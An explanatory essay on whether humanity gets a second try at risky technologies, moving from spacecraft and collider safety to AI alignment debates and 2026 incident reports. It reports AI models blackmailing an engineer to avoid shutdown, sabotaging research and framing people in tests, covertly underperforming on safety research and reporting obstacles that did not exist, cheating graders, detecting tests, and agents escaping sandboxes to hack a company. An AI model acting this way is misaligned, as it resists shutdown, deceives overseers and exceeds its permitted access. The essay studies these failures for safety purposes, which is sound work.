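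The manufacturer had adapted much of the spacecraft from Earth-orbiting satellites. Those satellites normally pressurised their tanks soon after launch, so their valves had never had to hold back oxidiser for eleven months, and no ground test had combined that length of time with a vacuum and weightlessness. Yudkowsky points out that NASA lost the mission despite its long experience, test chambers and excellent understanding of the physics.

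### The telescope that worked

NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope on 25 December 2021 towards a point 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth. Astronauts had corrected the Hubble telescope's blurred images in 1993, three years after its launch, but nobody could visit Webb. Webb was also too large to fit in its rocket unfolded, so it had to open in space over about two weeks. A 2018 review had counted 344 single points of failure, items whose failure could ruin the mission by itself, and most of them were involved in the unfolding.

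If each of the 344 items had worked 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them worked would have been

0.99³⁴⁴ ≈ 0.03

or 3 per cent. At 99.9 per cent each, it would have been 71 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of success, engineers needed an average failure rate of about 1 in 6,700 per item.

Engineers tested the James Webb Space Telescope on the ground to find failures before launch. Its thin sunshield tore during a practice unfolding in 2017. The next year, screws and washers came off the sunshield's covers after a test that imitated the noise of a launch. Engineers also cooled the mirrors and instruments for about three months in a giant vacuum chamber. During the real unfolding, controllers sent the commands in stages and paused to check the motors and power supply before tightening the sunshield. The telescope cost about $10 billion and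 launched at least ten years later than NASA had first planned.

Three missions are too few to establish why some succeed, and luck must have played a part, but the differences between them are informative. Webb's engineers rehearsed with the telescope they were going to fly, and its controllers could watch each stage and stop. Mars Observer relied on parts that had worked in other conditions, and it was out of contact at its most dangerous moment. Viking's engineers changed a system that every later correction depended on.

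Webb's success is weak evidence about the next telescope. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, one success in one trial is consistent with a failure probability of up to 95 per cent. Most of the reason for confidence comes from the hundreds of smaller ground tests, which engineers could run because vacuum, cold and vibration are fairly easy to reproduce.

NASA also survived its losses, so while a space mission may be a one-shot problem for the scientists who spent years on it, it isn't one for humanity. After losing Mars Observer, NASA flew copies of most of the spacecraft's instruments on later missions, starting with Mars Global Surveyor, which reached Mars in 1997.

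### Precedents in nature

Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008 at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth. They suggested that colliding protons might create a tiny black hole that would grow until it swallowed the planet, or a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter that could convert ordinary matter into more of itself. Nobody could safely test either idea by running the collider to see what happened.

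Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, argued mainly from a natural precedent. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Earth for billions of years, some with more energy than the collider can produce. They also hit the Sun and other stars. If such collisions were dangerous, these bodies would not have lasted. For strangelets, Ellis and colleagues also used measurements from an earlier American collider, which agreed with simple models in which strangelets are very unlikely.

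Cosmic-ray collisions match collider collisions in energy, but they are an incomplete precedent for black holes because their products move faster. Any black hole that a cosmic ray created in the atmosphere would be moving close to the speed of light and might pass straight through the Earth. Two protons that meet head-on in a collider could create one slow enough for the Earth's gravity to hold.

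*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a study of the legal and scientific dispute, reports that CERN's 2003 review had relied on a different argument, that tiny black holes evaporate. Most physicists believe they do, but nobody has seen it happen. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano asked what would follow if they did not. They found that in some theories black holes would grow so slowly that the Sun would die before they destroyed the Earth. In theories where they would grow faster, cosmic rays would also have created black holes on white dwarfs, the remains of dead stars. White dwarfs are dense enough to stop even a fast black hole, which would then have destroyed the star long ago. Astronomers can see old white dwarfs, so the danger is not real. Johnson notes that this part of the argument relied on eight particular stars.

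This evidence avoids the problem of looking back as a survivor, because people could still exist if black holes had destroyed white dwarfs elsewhere.

The argument has to be repeated for a more powerful machine. *Microscopic Black Hole Events in Future Hadron Colliders* (2024) repeats it for a proposed collider with about seven times the energy. In theories with more than six dimensions, a stable black hole would again take longer than the lifetime of the Solar System to grow to a visible size, and astronomical evidence supports the conclusion that the machine would be safe.

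CERN could still learn from ordinary accidents. Nine days after the first beam circulated in its collider, a faulty electrical connection released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel and damaged dozens of magnets. Nobody was hurt, and engineers spent more than a year repairing the machine and improving its protection. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) concludes from this that designers should plan for credible failures from the earliest stage and cannot simply copy one machine's protection to another.

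Few planetary-scale technologies have a natural precedent as good as cosmic rays are for particle colliders. Volcanic eruptions are a partial precedent for aerosol injection, but they don't show what happens when the particles stay up for decades. Mirror bacteria have no natural precedent.

### When the calculation may be wrong

Johnson (2017) reports in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* that physicists had published no figure for the risk of a black-hole disaster, but that Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) explain in *Probing the Improbable* that people should not take such a figure at face value, because an expert who calculates a risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The theory may be wrong, the model may leave something out, or the arithmetic may contain a mistake.

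Good scientists make all of these mistakes. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was tens of millions of years old, partly because he assumed that heat moved through its interior only by conduction. It is about 4.5 billion years old. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one program reported thruster force in pounds and another treated the figures as newtons.

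The total risk therefore has two parts:

total risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the calculated risk is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The total is

0.999 × 0.000000001 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Almost all of it comes from the second part. If the physicists improved their calculation until it gave 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would still be about one in a million. With eight billion people on the Earth, that is equivalent to an average of 8,000 deaths.

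The result depends on two numbers that nobody can measure well.

| Chance the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million |

Ord presented the idea at a conference in Oxford in 2008, using journals' retraction rate as a guide to how often a published argument is seriously flawed. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that Mangano objected furiously: "I can apply that estimate of a 1-in-1,000 chance to everything." Ord replied that his analysis applied only to experiments that might threaten humanity's existence, because people can correct other mistakes afterwards.

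Mangano had a point, since any argument might be flawed, including an argument that boiling a kettle is safe. But the kettle and the collider differ in the risk that remains if the safety argument fails. Even then, hardly anyone would put the chance of the kettle destroying the world at 1 in 1,000. That figure is probably too high for the collider as well, because if the argument about white dwarfs were wrong, black holes might still evaporate, or the collider might be unable to make them.

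Practical Ethics, an Oxford University blog, criticised CERN for emphasising odds that assumed the theory was completely correct. One remedy is for a risk assessment to use at least two arguments that rely on different assumptions. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In the example above, the total risk would fall from 1 in a million to about 1 in 500 million.

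As with programs written by separate teams, flaws in the two arguments may not be independent. If only 5 per cent of the flaws affected both, the total would be about one in 20 million. The people who check an argument can also share the blind spots of those who made it. Mangano helped write both the paper on white dwarfs and the official review that relied on it, and four of that review's five authors worked at CERN. They were among the people best qualified to judge, but a second team with no stake in the collider might have been more likely to notice anything they had missed.

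## Will advanced AI allow a second try?

AI developers can learn from their failures as long as their systems are too weak to take control from people, and hardly anyone in the debate denies this. People disagree about how far these lessons will still apply once a system is strong enough to take control. In recent experiments, some lessons carried over to new situations, but others did not.

### The first critical try

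In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Much of the list concerned alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims people intend. He argued that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, meaning the first time AI systems could take control from humanity.

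In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky accepts that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but argues that once they are running a powerful enough system, they cannot learn from a catastrophic mistake. He thinks researchers with unlimited retries would find out within a hundred years which ideas work, so he does not call the problem impossible. He would also accept a powerful, useful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

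Yudkowsky's technical argument is about how AI models are trained. Developers typically score a model's outputs and adjust the model to improve its score. They cannot do this with outputs that would kill them, so they have to train the model where mistakes are harmless and rely on its good behaviour continuing where they are dangerous. Yudkowsky expects many faults to appear only in the dangerous setting, because a more capable system has options that a weaker one lacks. For example, a system might behave well only until it has a chance to take control.

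Developers could try to produce such faults early, in the laboratory. According to Yudkowsky, this helps only if they predict every dangerous fault, create it in a weaker system, and find a fix that still works in a stronger one. Biologists did something similar when they tried to make dangerous bacteria with recombinant DNA, but they could keep even the most dangerous bacteria they made in a sealed room.

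### The Maginot Line

In May 2026 Yudkowsky wrote a longer version, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, because he thought critics kept misunderstanding him. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Besides the two lost spacecraft discussed earlier, his main example is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts France began building in 1929 to stop a sudden German attack.

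The French had studied the First World War carefully. Underground railways supplied the forts, which had air conditioning. They left the wooded Ardennes less well defended because they expected an invading army to take at least three days to get through, and probably a week, which would give them time to move troops there. In May 1940 the Germans came through quickly, with aircraft protecting their columns, and France fell within weeks. The French had discovered the fault in their plan, but it was too late to correct it.

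Yudkowsky imagines a French official objecting that the army would get many tries, because soldiers would fight many times and France would survive the loss of any one of them. He calls this a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must be like its parts. A new shoe company can redesign its shoe many times and still have only enough money to launch once. Similarly, AI developers might recover from hundreds of small failures and still have only one chance to get the whole project right. Gradual progress may not help, just as France had no time to rebuild its defences between one German battalion crossing the border and the next.

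The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't show that failure is likely. Germany's invasion of France was also a gamble, and it worked. France had allies who learned from its defeat and helped liberate it four years later, whereas an irrecoverable AI failure would leave no such allies.

Yudkowsky's argument that failure is likely also depends on the claim that conditions will change a great deal when AI systems become able to take control. He compares the problem to deciding whether to trust somebody with a billion dollars. Lending the person ten dollars first reveals little, because even a thief might pay it back for the chance to steal a billion. Yudkowsky thinks the change from a weak AI to a superintelligence will be far greater than the change from a ground test to a space flight. Developers also understand the inside of an AI model much less well than NASA understood fuel and valves.

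The ten-dollar loan comparison is a good argument against relying on good behaviour alone. But banks also check a person's history, limit what one employee can do and audit the accounts. AI developers can look for similar evidence by examining a model's internal workings or studying how its training shaped it. The comparison doesn't show how much these methods can reveal, which remains an open question.

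### Learning something and learning enough

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on human judgments, answered the original list within weeks. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) agreed that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but said Yudkowsky often confuses this with the separate claim that people can learn nothing about alignment before then.

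Christiano expected researchers to learn a lot by creating small examples of alignment failures and testing ways to fix them. He also expected developers to keep training their models as capabilities gradually increased, so lessons would not have to carry over across one very large increase. Researchers could also study deception in advance, and solving it would let them study problems that they might otherwise never discover.

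Christiano was less hopeful about the companies. An airline will not keep buying aircraft that break up, but a company can sell a very useful AI product without having solved alignment. Commercial failure might therefore not force developers to solve alignment before it was too late. He thought this made the problem much harder for institutions, though not so much harder for scientists.

In the discussion under Yudkowsky's 2026 essay, one defender explained that Yudkowsky is asking whether people can learn enough. Yudkowsky denies having said that they can learn nothing. Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, had complained in 2022 that the phrase "first critical try" played down ordinary trial and error. In the 2026 discussion, he restated his view that each new level of AI capability brings some chance of irrecoverable catastrophe, and that work with weaker systems can substantially reduce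 that chance. He thinks how much this work helps depends on how long people have, how well they use the time and how similar the weaker systems are to the stronger ones. Another commenter called the dispute quantitative and said the essay contained no argument that could settle the numbers.

A simple calculation shows why the numbers matter so much. Suppose a system able to take control would have *n* faults, any one of which would lead to disaster. Suppose developers have a chance *t* of finding and permanently fixing each fault while working on weaker systems. If the faults are independent, the chance that none remains is

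tⁿ

| Chance of fixing each fault beforehand | No fault remains, out of 3 | No fault remains, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 73% | 35% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% |

Developers who fixed 90 per cent of the faults would have learned a great deal, but they would probably still fail if there were ten faults. Christiano's hopes are reasonable if there are few faults or nearly every lesson carries over. Nobody knows how many faults there will be or what share of the lessons will carry over. The faults may also have common causes, in which case one correction could remove several of them and the odds would be better than those in the table.

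People may also face more than one critical try, because each generation of AI may help to build the next. A commenter who described war games at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that people would have about a two-thirds chance of getting through one critical try if that were the only difficulty. Their chance of getting through two would be

(2/3)² ≈ 0.44

or less than half. The commenter suggested two ways to improve the odds. Very realistic tests would make the dangerous situation less new, and layers of monitoring and backup would make a failure less likely to be catastrophic.

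### Four kinds of decisive advantage

In 2024, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined whether there has to be a first critical try. There will be one only if AI systems at some point have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that they would succeed if they tried to take over. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of decisive strategic advantage.

| Kind of advantage | How a takeover would happen | Can people stop AI systems from gaining it? |
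|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One system does it alone | Possibly, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough to resist any single system |
| Coordination | Several systems work together | Harder, because people may need some AI systems to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many systems seek power at about the same time without working together | Harder still, because preventing the systems from cooperating is not enough |
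| Long-term correlation | Many systems seek power over a longer period | Easier than in the short-term case, because people have time to notice and correct each attempt |

The idea of a single critical try fits best if one AI system could take over alone, because the outcome would depend on what that system does. If several systems could take over together, there would still be a first moment when they were able to, but they would succeed only if enough of them took part. If separate failures accumulated slowly, the situation would be much closer to ordinary trial and error, since people could contain one failure and learn from it before the next.

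Carlsmith also points out that a critical try is not necessarily dangerous. Someone drinking from a new bottle of water has only one chance to be right that it contains no deadly poison, but the risk is tiny. With AI, the danger depends on how likely the systems are to seek control, and people may not recognise when the systems first become able to take it.

Yudkowsky objects that a plan to make AI systems restrain one another would itself get only one try. That is true of any last line of defence. Such a defence could still be useful, but people would need good evidence that it would work before they relied on it.

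The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2025 that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet, which will change society over decades. Organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially for dangerous work, and would normally give an AI system important responsibilities only after it had done well with smaller ones. Like Wildavsky, they recommend resilience, because they expect society to have time to notice problems and adapt. If they are right, most AI failures will be local and people will get many more tries.

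Narayanan and Kapoor's account of adoption is convincing for hospitals and banks but less so for AI companies, which can use a new model in their own research before anybody else adopts it. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano said that each improvement in AI could then speed up the next. He cited a test of freelance jobs that take about ten hours. AI systems did about 40 per cent of them acceptably by November 2026, up from fewer than 2 per cent a year earlier. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that ability is not the same as adoption, but the delay between the two may be very short inside an AI company.

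Some alignment researchers also expect many tries. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, published in early 2026, quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. He argued that new models cost too much and improve too smoothly for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said developers could improve their safeguards gradually along with their models. But he said they were still working "on easy mode" because the models were not yet really superhuman.

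### Putting up bumpers

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a proposal in 2025 to apply failure and correction directly to alignment. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* takes its name from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The proposal is for early systems about as capable as human experts:

1. Developers train a model to be helpful, harmless and honest.
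2. They check it with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and testing its behaviour.
3. If they find a warning sign, they look for the likely cause.
4. They return to an earlier stage of training, change whatever seems to have caused the problem and train the model again.
5. When they find no more warning signs, they release the model gradually and keep monitoring it. If a serious warning sign appears, they go back to step 3.

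This closely resembles the loop that engineers use for military equipment. Looking for the cause of a problem helps developers avoid just hiding a symptom, although they may have to settle for a rough diagnosis. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude 3.7 sometimes cheated on coding tasks by exploiting flaws in how they were graded. Anthropic found the problem before training ended and partly corrected it.

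The plan assumes that the warning signs will stop after a reasonably small number of rounds, and that a model without warning signs is very likely to be aligned. Anthropic acknowledges a weakness in the second assumption. If developers keep changing a model until it passes the same tests, they may select a model that is good at passing tests.

Suppose each attempt at training has a chance *a* of producing an aligned model, which always passes, and a misaligned model passes with probability *e*. If developers release the first model that passes, the chance that it is misaligned is

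(1 − a)e / (a + (1 − a)e)

The table assumes that the tests miss 1 per cent of misaligned models.

| Chance that an attempt produces an aligned model | Average number of attempts before one passes | Chance that the released model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1% |
| 10% | 9 | 8% |
| 1% | 50 | 50% |

The same tests are therefore reassuring if alignment is fairly easy but nearly worthless if it is very hard. Developers can improve on these figures by learning from each failed attempt, which raises *a*. They can also do worse if their changes only teach the model to pass the tests, which raises *e*.

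Anthropic thinks that with half a dozen excellent and varied testing methods, developers might run the loop thousands of times without weakening the tests much. With only two or three methods, even a few rounds could weaken the tests too much. But different tests may miss the same problems, just as separately written programs may contain the same errors.

Anthropic doesn't expect the method to work indefinitely. Once systems are far better than people at reasoning, they may be harder to align, and human researchers may no longer be able to tell whether the tests are adequate. Anthropic hopes that by then, reliable human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research. The alignment of these early systems would then be extremely important, because people would depend on them to prepare for the later ones.

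### Lessons that carried over

The best way to find out how far alignment lessons carry over is to teach a model in one kind of situation and test it in another. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) did this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They put Claude models in fictional dilemmas where bad behaviour would help the model reach a goal. In one, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In others, it could sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

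The bad behaviour was an example of a lesson from chatbots that did not apply to models with more autonomy. Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models to behave well almost entirely through ordinary conversations, which had been enough for chatbots but not for models that could read email and act on their own.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted temptations very similar to those in the test. The rate of bad behaviour fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and to about 1 per cent with nearly three times as much of this material.

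They then tried quite different examples, in which a person with an ethical dilemma asked the AI for advice, so the AI faced no temptation itself. Training on these examples worked as well as the best of the earlier training, with about a twenty-eighth as much text. The model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests, whereas Kutasov and colleagues found that training on close copies of the original test did not reduce bad behaviour on separate tests.

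In another experiment, researchers trained a model on stories about AIs behaving well and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have. The rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent. In related experiments, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

These results support Christiano's view that people can learn useful things about alignment by experiment. They also show how a test can mislead. A developer who looked only at the original test would have thought that close copies of it worked very well. The researchers discovered the difference by comparing results from other tests.

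The results do not show that the lessons will carry over to much more capable systems. Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Anthropic's smaller models, and they say their checks cannot rule out catastrophic behaviour in situations they did not test. Failures also did no harm in any of the tested situations.

Other research at Anthropic has produced mixed evidence. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models given identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on the documents they had been trained on beforehand. After Anthropic reported progress on the blackmail test, researchers looked at other simulated workplaces and found new kinds of failure, such as altering records. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in December 2026 that alignment training often generalises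 poorly and changes Claude's behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### A fault that the previous model did not have

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found a different problem in GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, the month before releasing it. The model sometimes did poor work on safety research without telling staff. For example, it gave up on solutions that worked or reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher's project made no progress for days, then advanced quickly with a different model.

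IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese report on OpenAI's findings, describes how the company tested this. Researchers prepared pairs of programming tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one task look like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. They scored the model's work against a list of requirements it could not see.

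Astra met about 10 per cent of the requirements when the task looked like safety research and 16 per cent when it looked like capabilities research. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no difference. Astra's gap was close to zero early in reinforcement learning and grew to six percentage points as training continued.

| Cases included | Gap in requirements met |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
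| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without a stated intention to hold back help secretly | 4.7 points |
| Also without any sign of ethical doubt | 0.75 points |

The last row suggests that ethical doubts contributed to the poor work, but doesn't prove it, since the tasks that raised doubts may have differed in other ways. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research, and thought excessive caution was the simplest explanation. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50 per cent larger. A model might also reasonably have refused some of the tasks openly.

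thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, a newsletter article, quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who thought that such a surprise showed that developers did not understand their models and should back off. One can also read it as a success for trial and error, because staff noticed the fault, measured it and published the results. Both readings are partly right. Tests of the previous model could not have revealed the fault, because that model did not have it, and OpenAI's automatic monitors mostly missed it. The researchers had time to investigate because the harm was wasted work. But the fault affected the very research that people would rely on to make the next model safer, and OpenAI had still not established its exact cause.

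### Incidents that people survived

AI systems have also caused trouble outside the laboratory. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, broke out of a secure test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that similar incidents occurred at Anthropic and that OpenAI paused some development in August, partly to make sure it could monitor its models.

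OpenAI then based a test on the incident, giving models difficult or impossible tasks and checking whether they went beyond the target they had permission to attack. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time when it ran without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. OpenAI appears to have completed the whole cycle of failure and correction in about two months.

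The score of zero is less reassuring because Astra can often detect when it is being tested. Transformer's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra, launched on Thursday, is “the world’s most intelligent* reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found its tests of Astra less informative for this reason. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models were becoming harder to oversee.

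One correction also did not prevent the next incident. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes how, on 20 September, an internal OpenAI research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to be offline. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and some other work on its most powerful models until it had added more precautions. The same month, in much the way the bumpers method is meant to work, it dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits or describe its actions accurately.

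People survived every incident that companies have disclosed so far and were able to study it. This shows that people can still learn from failures in today's systems and correct them, but it is weak evidence about a system able to take control, because nobody has yet faced one. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano says that the incidents caused "very small-scale harms", but that similar behaviour in much more powerful systems might cause irreversible harm.

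### Christiano's warning

Christiano defended the value of learning from weaker systems in 2022. In November 2026, by then a board member of the OpenAI Foundation, he gave a much more pessimistic assessment in a series of public lectures in Toronto. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) quotes him as saying "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years".

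*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) summarises Christiano's reasons for alarm in its introduction to the lectures. Developers train models to get high scores, and the models increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly, the same weakness Anthropic acknowledged in its bumpers. Christiano thinks the Hugging Face incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not treat people as obstacles or aim to take complete control.

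He put the chance of a takeover at roughly even if companies built AI as fast as they could. He expects the real chance to be lower because they will not go that fast. Infobae reports that he has no mathematical model for these figures and calls any number a subjective opinion. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 per cent within one year and 15 per cent within three.

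The warning deserves attention because Christiano knows the field well and did not share the view that early experiments would be of little use. But outsiders cannot easily check it, because the companies hold much of the evidence about how fast AI is improving. His two positions are compatible. In 2022 he already thought companies might build dangerous systems before solving alignment, however much researchers could learn from weaker ones. He now thinks companies should probably slow down immediately, so they have time to build the security and risk management they would need in order to stop later.
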